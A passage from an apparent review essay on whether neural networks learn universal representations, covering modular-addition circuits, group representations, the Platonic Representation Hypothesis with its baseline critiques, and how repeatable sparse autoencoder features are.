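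A network that kept the two numbers' embeddings side by side instead of adding them did differ. Its phases were unequal, and the pairs of numbers formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, and suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one shared shape or a projection of it.

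The evidence about the first step is strong, but it doesn't show that the two algorithms are identical throughout. The published clock and pizza networks still behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues removed circles, so they may share a first step and diverge later. The shared shape is also less surprising than it sounds. Once a network has placed each input on a circle, the possible pairs form a torus, and the answers form a circle because the task is modular addition. Any accurate network that starts with circles therefore has to map the torus to the circle. Training could have produced a network that didn't use circles, or one that didn't pass through a disc on the way to the answer.

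McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and propose one algorithm for all these networks. It is a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows it to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second to 4, 9 or 14, so the number must be 14.

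A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to supply such clues, but waves can supply approximate ones. In the table for 3 + 6, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second to 2, 5 and 6, and the third to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members are neighbours on the circle for that frequency, though not necessarily in ordinary counting order. The abstract algorithm uses each of a handful of frequencies to narrow the answer down to an approximate coset, then chooses the number that all the cosets share. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a textbook search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The clock and the pizza would then be two implementations of the same algorithm.

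The proposal makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues model the score as a sum of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies and prove a sufficient condition for a clear win. For at least an even chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, it is enough that

m > 2 ln n / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 59 and six for n = 1,000. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. Accuracy usually survived when the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. Networks that added modulo 66 also preferred frequencies that divide it exactly, which is possible because the relabelling argument makes all frequencies equivalent only when the modulus is prime.

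Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, like those of He and colleagues, are an exception to the logarithmic rule because they use every frequency. Adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why, and nobody else has yet explained it.

### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses groups to test universality because they provide a large family of related tasks. Mathematicians can also list in advance the building blocks from which a network could make a solution.

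These are called irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. For modular addition, the main ones are rotation matrices, one kind for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. For rotations, this sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

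Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and reported that all of them used this algorithm. The representations the networks learned varied. In 50 further runs on S₅, the networks could learn six representations, not counting a trivial one. They most often learned two, but sometimes more, and one of the six never appeared. A one-dimensional representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, was usually learned first. The order after that was inconsistent. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favour representations with fewer dimensions, but this was only a tendency.

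Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that shared principles underlie circuits that differ in their details. Only the weak version is true here. It is still informative in this case, because the list of possible representations is finite and known in advance. They compare this list to a periodic table.

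Other researchers disputed the algorithm itself. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) took apart networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and found circuits that split the problem by subgroups, smaller groups inside the large one. Then, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both accounts had missed much of the structure and offered a third that combines them. Different accounts therefore may not mean different mechanisms, since two teams can describe the same kind of network so differently that it seems to have two algorithms.

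The most ambitious claim about groups is that researchers can calculate where training will lead before it starts. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) studies networks that memorise their training pairs of S₅ elements within about 400 steps but take a median of 64,050 steps to get new pairs right. From the group's multiplication table alone, Jeong, Kim and Hwang calculated that the learned embedding should end up in a region covering 16 of the 120 input dimensions. The theory allows a tie between two such regions, one for each of the four-dimensional representations. In 20 ordinary runs, the median share of the embedding inside the winning region was 90.5%, compared with 13.3% by chance. When they confined the network to this region from the start, it took 150 steps to get new pairs right.

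They also predicted that some networks would fail. A network that can detect only whether each rearrangement is even or odd cannot be right more than one time in 60, because 60 rearrangements are even and 60 are odd. Across 163 restricted set-ups, no network exceeded the accuracy limit calculated for its test pairs.

As with the virus shells, part of this result is a theorem and part is contingent. The accuracy limit is mathematical, so no network could break it. That gradient descent leads to the predicted region is a finding about training, and it held only partly. Eight of the 20 runs ended with only 33% to 57% of the embedding inside the region and were still accurate. All 20 runs broke the tie in the same way, and nobody has explained why, but when only 18% of the embedding started in the other region, all five runs went there instead. The method also requires a task with a known algebraic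 structure, so it can't be applied directly to language or photographs.

### The same picture from two networks

In group tasks, researchers at least found a description that the networks shared, at a level between their wiring and their answers. Kumar and colleagues compared a harder case: two networks that draw the same skull, one bred by visitors to a website and the other trained by gradient descent. The picture records a network's answer at every pixel, so two networks that draw the same picture agree on all their inputs.

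Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured when separate parts of the network handle what should be one thing, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a picture, for example, also changes the leaves in the background. The bred networks came close to the opposite, a unified, factored representation, in which one part of the network handles each idea and each idea can vary without changing the others.

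This difference doesn't affect the picture, but it does affect what happens when somebody changes the weights. Further training also changes the weights, so Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new things, generalising where data are sparse, and producing variations on what they have already learned.

Drawing a single picture is a very limited task, and Kumar and colleagues call it a toy domain. The target picture gives the correct colour at every point, so there are no unfamiliar inputs on which a tidy network could do better. A language model has to handle an enormous number of related tasks with the same weights, which might favour reusable parts much more than drawing one skull does. Each picture was also bred only once, in a process nobody can rerun, so the comparison cannot show how often breeding would produce a tidy network. The skulls do show that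 networks can behave identically on every input and still have very different internals.

### A precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists met the same problem in a small group of neurons that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The neurons produce a steady rhythm, with different cells firing in turn. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, which suggests that healthy animals may also differ a good deal in their connection strengths and cell properties.

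A law that gave the strength of a particular connection would therefore probably not hold from one animal to the next. "All these circuits produce the rhythm" is true of every working version, but only because the researchers selected them for producing it. Similarly, all the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed can add, because they chose networks that had learned to. An interesting generalisation has to be less specific than the individual settings but more specific than the behaviour used to select the cases.

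### When abstraction empties a claim

For addition modulo a prime such as 113, the possible descriptions run from the very specific to the trivial:

| Description | How widely it holds |
|---|---|
| Neuron 0 responds to frequency 42 | One network |
| The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | One of five seeds |
| The network takes the midpoint of the two numbers | Most networks of some architectures |
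| A few waves overlap only at the right answer | Most networks that McCracken and colleagues examined |
| The network gives the right sum | Every accurate network, by definition |

Whether there is a law about how networks add depends on which row of the table we use. In the same networks, a researcher who uses the second row will find contingency everywhere, while one who uses the fourth will find something close to a law. This somewhat weakens Beatty's argument, because showing that one description is contingent doesn't show that they all are. But anyone can get a universal claim by moving down the table, and the last row doesn't describe mechanisms, so even a network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would satisfy it.

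We can judge a description by what it rules out, as with circuits in language models. The description in the fourth row rules out the memorising network. It also predicts that removing the few important waves will destroy the network's accuracy and that removing the others will not, as Nanda and colleagues found.

Proofs offer a stricter test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, a method in which researchers use an explanation to prove that a network performs at or above a certain level. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee but requires no understanding, so researchers judge an explanation by how much computation it saves while keeping the guarantee nearly as strong. Wu and colleagues obtained such guarantees for a large fraction of their group networks. Many of the remaining networks turned out not to work in the way they had proposed. These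 failures show that an accurate network can fail to fit the account, which counts in its favour as a scientific claim.

The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose passes the first test only in part. Their definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on its size, so the complete set of numbers counts as one. The claim that neurons respond only on approximate cosets therefore rules nothing out by itself. The algorithm's content comes from the additional claims that neurons respond in waves and that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, either of which could have been false.

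A good test of McCracken and colleagues' template would be to try it on the accurate networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their circles were not clean enough. McCracken and colleagues fit waves to the neurons rather than to the arrangement of the numbers, so some of these networks may match the template unchanged. If they do, the template covers more than the clock and the pizza. If they match only after somebody loosens the definition of a wave or a coset, the template will cover more networks but be less specific.

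## Do different kinds of network converge on the same representations?

All accurate networks for modular addition give the same answers, so they must resemble each other to some extent. A network that processes photographs and one that processes English text have no answers in common, and they usually also differ in design, data and training goal. If they still learned similar representations, a law about representations could cover much more than one architecture or task.

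### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, whatever they were trained on. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually learn to model the reality that casts them.

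A representation, in this debate, is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For a vision model and a language model, their main measure works like this:

1. Take 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model.
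2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the closest representations. Do the same for each caption.
3. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same items in both models, and average this share over all the items.

Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a set of test tasks also resembled each other more. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Random picks would match about one time in a hundred, so the agreement is real but modest. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a genuine difference.

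"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task leaves fewer representations that suit all the tasks. Larger networks can compute a wider range of functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should stop a very large network from settling on an elaborate solution of its own.

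These are all claims about learning, and they say little about what the shared representation would be. For that, Huh and colleagues turned to the data. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description. Then the pictures of two events occur together as often as their descriptions do, so the PMI is the same for both. Some common training methods push a network to make the similarity between the representations of two items equal to the items' PMI plus a constant. In this idealised world, a vision model and a language model trained this way would learn the same similarities.

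Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails when information is lost in this way. They found that agreement rose with more detailed captions, as their argument implies.

Some critics object to the philosophy more than to the measurements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to one. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is. These are fair complaints about the name, but similarity could grow with capability even if there is no Platonic object.

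### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) made an earlier version of Huh and colleagues' point about additional tasks, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer and more similar its workable solutions are, so any two systems that can do a hard task will probably resemble each other. Their main evidence is that networks trained only to label photographs also predict how neurons respond in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, and do so better than shallower or untrained networks.

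Comparing networks with brains can help show whether a solution is an accident of history. Species that can do the same task may share a solution because only one kind works, or because they inherited it from a common ancestor, even though others would have worked. Studying more related species would not distinguish these explanations, but studying a network can help because it doesn't share their ancestry. Cao and Yamins expect networks to resemble the brain if the task allows only one kind of solution, but not if evolution happened on one of several. They also note that ideas from neuroscience had influenced the design of these networks decades earlier, so the test is not fully independent.

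Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned one version of the principle into theorems. They distinguish two ways for layers in networks A and B to match. In weak alignment, a single linear formula converts A's activations z into B's for every input x:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

where T is a fixed matrix and a a fixed list of numbers. In strong alignment, individual neurons match too, apart from their order and scale.

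Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. Where a network replaces negative values with zero, the graph of a neuron's output has a bend. A linear formula can stretch and mix such graphs, but it can't remove a bend or move it to different inputs. If A and B are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their bends must therefore occur at the same inputs, and the neurons responsible for them must match. The guarantee is

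share of A's neurons with a match ≥ m/d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number that networks of this design could use there and still do the task well enough. The number m serves as a measure of how hard the task is. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 600, then at least 60% of them must match.

The second theorem assumes less than the first. If two networks are weakly aligned only at the end, the alignment spreads backwards through the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant neurons. Zippering can fail for certain exceptional weights, but weights picked at random have zero probability of being among them. Yamins and Nayebi say they don't know whether real networks and brains are minimal, or whether training might favour the exceptional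 weights.

Results from GPT-2 suggest that minimality is the bigger problem. Nandan and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They found a match for only about one neuron in eighteen, and reported that the model hardly needed the others. If that surprising report is right, m/d is at most about 0.06, and the first theorem guarantees no more matches than they found. The theorem would then be true of GPT-2 but not very informative. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in large modern networks, because these networks keep improving as capacity is added. This argument is indirect, and they recommend measuring m by removing neurons or retraining with narrower layers.

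The theorems also apply to parts of transformers. Neurons and attention heads should match across networks, but the individual coordinates of the residual stream need not, which fits McCann's proposal about rotation. This doesn't prove the Platonic hypothesis, because contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task. Predicting captions and classifying photographs are different tasks, and learning about the same world constrains networks much less than learning the same task would.

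### What survives a fair baseline

Two networks with nothing in common can still get a similarity score well above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this chance score rises with the size of the networks, which is a serious problem for the hypothesis that representations converge as networks grow.

One cause is width, the length of the lists of numbers. Suppose two networks represent n inputs with unrelated random numbers, using lists of length d₁ and d₂. Every number in the first list has a true covariance of zero with every number in the second, but an estimate from n inputs will miss zero by a little. If each number has a variance of 1, the expected square of each miss is 1/(n − 1). There are d₁ × d₂ pairs, so the squares add up to

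d₁d₂/(n − 1)

Many popular measures use this total. After rescaling, their chance score grows roughly with d/n, which was as high as 8 in the comparisons of vision and language models. Counting shared neighbours avoids the problem, because the chance score for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) however long the lists are.

The other cause is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

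Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by measuring how well the same two networks score when nothing connects their inputs:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one.
2. Compare all the layers again, using the same shuffle for each, and record the best score.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold c that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Replace the original score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or with zero if s is below c.

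If the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, for example, the corrected score is 0.14. A perfect score remains 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The models' representations also matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

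Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on local structure, meaning which inputs they represent as neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours, but it is a considerably weaker claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites their result in support of a more general objection, that correlations between networks can't establish what a representation is about. If a feature is active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk, correlation alone can't establish whether it represents dogs and is mistakenly active for foxes, or represents both animals.

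*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the local and global measures used by Gröger and colleagues differed in more than scale. The local measure compared which items are related, while the global measures compared numerical similarities. The difference in results could therefore come from the kind of information compared and have little to do with scale.

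To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they compared minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items without forming a loop. For 1,024 items it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance after the correction, and scores generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the score for shared neighbours.

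They then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. A smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Local score kept | Global score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
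| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter tests were bound to lower the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The advantage of larger models also shrank at both scales as the test became stricter, which is stronger evidence. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge much more on which things are related than on the exact distances between them.

Their evidence that the convergence is global is less secure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and one link can join at most two items to their nearest neighbours. At least 512 of the 1,023 links therefore join nearest neighbours, so the tree is partly a local measure, and some of the 0.968 correlation comes from how the tree is constructed. You and colleagues say that the tree captures only one form of global structure. A better test would use only the links that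 join distant groups of items.

### A pattern that needs no network

All of these scores average over many concepts. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, instead studied a single kind of representation in detail, and found that networks can agree on a striking pattern without having learned the same thing. (The title borrows the biologists' term.)

One study looked at how language models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each number starts out as a list of values called an embedding. A Fourier transform shows how strongly these values rise and fall in regular cycles as the numbers increase. A spike at period 10, for example, means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers.

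Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined, including transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, language models of other designs, and older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of values. The spikes also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no network, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours.

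The spikes might still mean that the networks had learned something about remainders, such as which numbers end in 3. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read information off a network's activations or embeddings by a weighted sum. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the period, and they report κ as a percentage. At period 10, guessing gets 10% of last digits right, which gives a κ of 0. They trained networks of several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The transformer reached a κ of 85, meaning the probe got about 87% of last digits right. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that reads text in sequence and updates a memory as it goes, reached 78. An LSTM, an older design of the same general kind, stayed at chance, although it had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

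A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. If we sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit and average the embeddings in each group, the total power at period 10 and its harmonics (periods 5, 2 and so on) depends only on how far apart the ten averages are. If this power is zero, the averages coincide and a linear probe can't do better than chance. But the power doesn't measure how widely each group is spread, so it can be high even when the groups overlap.

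Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an embedding that consists of a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n with its last digit removed)

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 3 all lie between 15 and 18, and those ending in 4 between 20 and 23, so a probe can easily tell them apart. If B is 31 instead, the numbers ending in 3 lie at 15, 46, 77 and so on up to 3,084, and numbers with every other ending are scattered among them. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, each of which contains every ending, so its accuracy falls to about 11%. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

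The LSTM's embeddings have the same problem in many dimensions. Numbers with the same last digit vary enormously in some directions, which obscures the differences between last digits. The LSTM's design at least partly causes this, since κ rose from chance to 39 at period 10 and to 85 at period 2 when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information skip past a layer.

They argue that earlier studies, including the one by Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, were therefore wrong to infer structure from Fourier spikes. This is a good warning, but it weakens Nanda and colleagues' conclusion less, because they also removed the frequencies and saw performance collapse. A probe can show that information is available, but not that the network uses it. There is some indirect evidence of use, because when Fu and colleagues trained their models further on addition, the one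 with readable remainders learned much faster than one without them.

### Changing the data, then the learner

Fu and colleagues also studied where the readable remainders come from by training the same transformer on altered text or limiting which tokens it could use together. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, but κ did not.

| Change | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
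| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into stretches of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into stretches of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

The model therefore learns about last digits from several sources, including the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Removing one of these sources lowers κ, but not to zero. The random replacement in the last row destroys all of them and leaves only the frequencies, which are enough to produce the spikes.

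Changing the training method also changed κ, even with the same text. Switching the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) lowered the transformer's κ from 85.4 to 72.1 but slightly raised κ for Mamba-2, another design.

Networks trained only on addition acquired the pattern differently. The models' vocabulary splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, so to add two nine-digit numbers a network has to add block by block and carry. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. Networks trained on this task learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly with either optimizer. When both numbers and their sum fitted into a single block, the task did not require remainders, and the representations differed from one seed to another.

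The periods also depended on the number system. Networks trained to add in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the spikes fell at arbitrary places and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that networks learn these remainders if the base is a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. 15 is 3 times 5, but 16 can't be split this way. They tried only three bases, so this could be a coincidence. If they are right, networks should learn remainders for 3 and 4 in base 12 and show no such pattern in base 9.

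### Why the months form a circle

For some concepts, researchers can predict the shape of the representation from the text alone. Language models place the months of the year in a circle and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces both shapes to a symmetry in how often words occur together. How strongly two months are associated in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March are about as closely associated as June and August.

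Karkada and colleagues proved the result for word embeddings, which learn only from such co-occurrences. These models build embeddings from the strongest patterns in a table that is close to the PMI of every pair of words. For the months, the symmetry means that each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The basic patterns of any table like this are waves, whatever the numbers in it. The embedding of month t therefore consists of pairs of values

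aₙ cos(2πnt/12) and aₙ sin(2πnt/12), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

With n = 1, the pair goes around a circle once a year, in steps of 30 degrees. The size of each wave depends on how quickly the association between months fades with distance. If it fades exponentially, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, then

aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is the distance over which it fades, measured in half-years. When σ is 1, the once-a-year wave is about twice as large as the twice-a-year wave. This is why a plot of the two largest components shows a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve.

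Karkada and colleagues deleted all 144 entries for pairs of months from the word co-occurrence data, and embeddings of moderate size still put the months in a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near December and "beach" near August. The season affects so much of the vocabulary that deleting those entries makes little difference.

Large language models have circles and curves that look much like the predicted ones, but the proof doesn't cover them. Unlike a word embedding, a language model can use context to distinguish the month "May" from other uses of the word. Karkada and colleagues found that the representations of the months are arranged more circularly in later layers when the prompt makes clear that the words are months, but their theory doesn't explain how this happens.

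### Is convergence a law of learning or a fact about the data?

When many kinds of network share a representation, it may be because they learn in similar ways or because they learn from similar data. To find out which, researchers have to change the data while keeping the learner fixed, and then change the learner while keeping the data fixed, because more examples of convergence won't distinguish the two explanations.

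The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 come from the data. They appear in every network design that Fu and colleagues tried, but they also appear in a plain count of the numbers in the text. Someone who had looked only at the networks might have mistaken the spikes for a universal law of how networks learn numbers.

The readable remainders depend on both the data and the learner. They disappear if the text has only the right frequencies, and an LSTM trained on the full text doesn't have them either. A law about them would have to specify the learner as well as the data, because it would not hold for every network trained on ordinary text.

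The circle of months comes closest to a law. A network will form the circle if the association between words depends only on their distance along a cycle and the network represents the strongest patterns of co-occurrence. Researchers can check the first condition by counting words before they train anything, and can predict what different counts would produce. This makes it a conditional law of the kind Sober wanted, and like the rule for virus shells, it combines a theorem with a contingent fact. The theorem is that a learner of this kind must form a circle when the table of co-occurrences has this symmetry. The contingent fact is that people write about twelve months in a repeating year, which is an accident of human history, like the habit of counting in tens.

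Such laws may still hold when the training data changes, if they describe how representations depend on the data. The claim that language models represent numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10 would probably fail for models trained on text from a civilisation that counted in fifteens. A more general claim, that the periods follow the number system, could still hold, and the results for base 15 suggest that it might. It is also more useful, because it can be used to predict what would happen if the data changed.

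The source of the agreement between vision and language models is harder to identify. Some of it depends on training data. CLIP models, which learn from pictures with their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, and the agreement fell after the CLIP models were trained further to classify photographs. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers tend to choose similar designs and aim for humanlike behaviour, which could produce convergence without any law of nature. But vision models trained without captions also agree with language models more than expected by chance. Either the pictures and the text carry some of the same information about the world, as Huh and colleagues believe, or the people who made both paid attention to the same things.

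Even a well-supported law about representations wouldn't explain how a network uses them, so much of interpretability's work would remain. Karkada and colleagues suggest dividing the field into two research programmes, one that predicts representations from the pressures of training and one that works out how a network combines them to produce its behaviour. The work on the circle of months belongs to the first. The clock and pizza networks both began by placing numbers on circles, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at the later steps to see how each network added.

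## Are the catalogued features parts of the network or products of the method?

The claim "All large language models have a feature for legal citations" can be a law only if features belong to the networks and don't depend on how researchers look for them. If a slightly different method would have found other features in the same network, the claim is partly about the method. Neurons don't raise this problem, because engineers define them before training starts. But because of superposition, researchers mostly look for features as directions in activation space, and they need a tool to find them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a network trained from random weights.

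### From activations to a list of features

A common version of the procedure goes like this:

1. Run a large amount of text through a trained network and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, h.
2. Multiply h by a matrix W, add a list of constants b, and set all but the k largest results to zero. The outcome is a much longer list, z, with only k active entries.
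3. Rebuild the activations from those entries with a second matrix: ĥ = Vz + c. Each entry of z has its own column in V, and this column is a direction in the space of activations.
4. Adjust W, V, b and c by gradient descent to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible.
5. For each entry, collect the passages where it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.

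Each direction, with its description, is one feature in the catalogue. The researcher chooses k and the length of z, so the number of features isn't a discovery about the network. Step 4 also rewards only accurate reconstruction, regardless of how the network's later layers use the activations.

### One network, two catalogues

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For a small Pythia model and dictionaries of 32,768 features, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B,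 a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. Its assigned partner in another run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single run therefore misses features that a researcher would want to find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and not a complete list of what the model uses.

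None of this variation can come from the network's training, because there was only one network. So if someone trained two language models, made a dictionary for each and found that 42% of the features matched, that would not show that the models differed at all.

### Do the common features recur?

Small dictionaries are far more repeatable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences a model writes while it works through a problem. They trained it with five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the features matched.

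Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation. Suppose that every representation is a sum of a few items from a fixed, very long list of "atomic" features. They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other list describes the representations as economically. A competing list must either be longer or sometimes need at least twice as many features for one text. They also prove that a dictionary too short to hold all the atoms will still contain the most common ones. Atom i is certain to be there if

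pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, m is the size of the dictionary and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify.

They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and has room for very few words. A single word for "tree beside a pavement" would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word and a second one for "without the pavement". Separate words for the tree and the pavement soon become the better choice.

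Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on one of these models, made by Google:

| Features in each dictionary | Matched | Share matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% | 42 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 532 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 14,912 |

The share of features that match falls as dictionaries grow, and Peng and colleagues call this consistent with what Paulo and Belrose found. (The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Peng and colleagues compared only the directions in V.) But the number of matched features rises from 470 to 17,856. Larger dictionaries recover more repeatable features and add unrepeatable ones even faster. The 17,856 matches make up only 54.5% of the largest dictionary, but the count is much more encouraging than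 the percentage for anyone who wants laws about features.

Other tests support the idea that common features are the repeatable ones. About 73% of the features in the dictionary of 4,096 directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, and more common features were more likely to have one in all five. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

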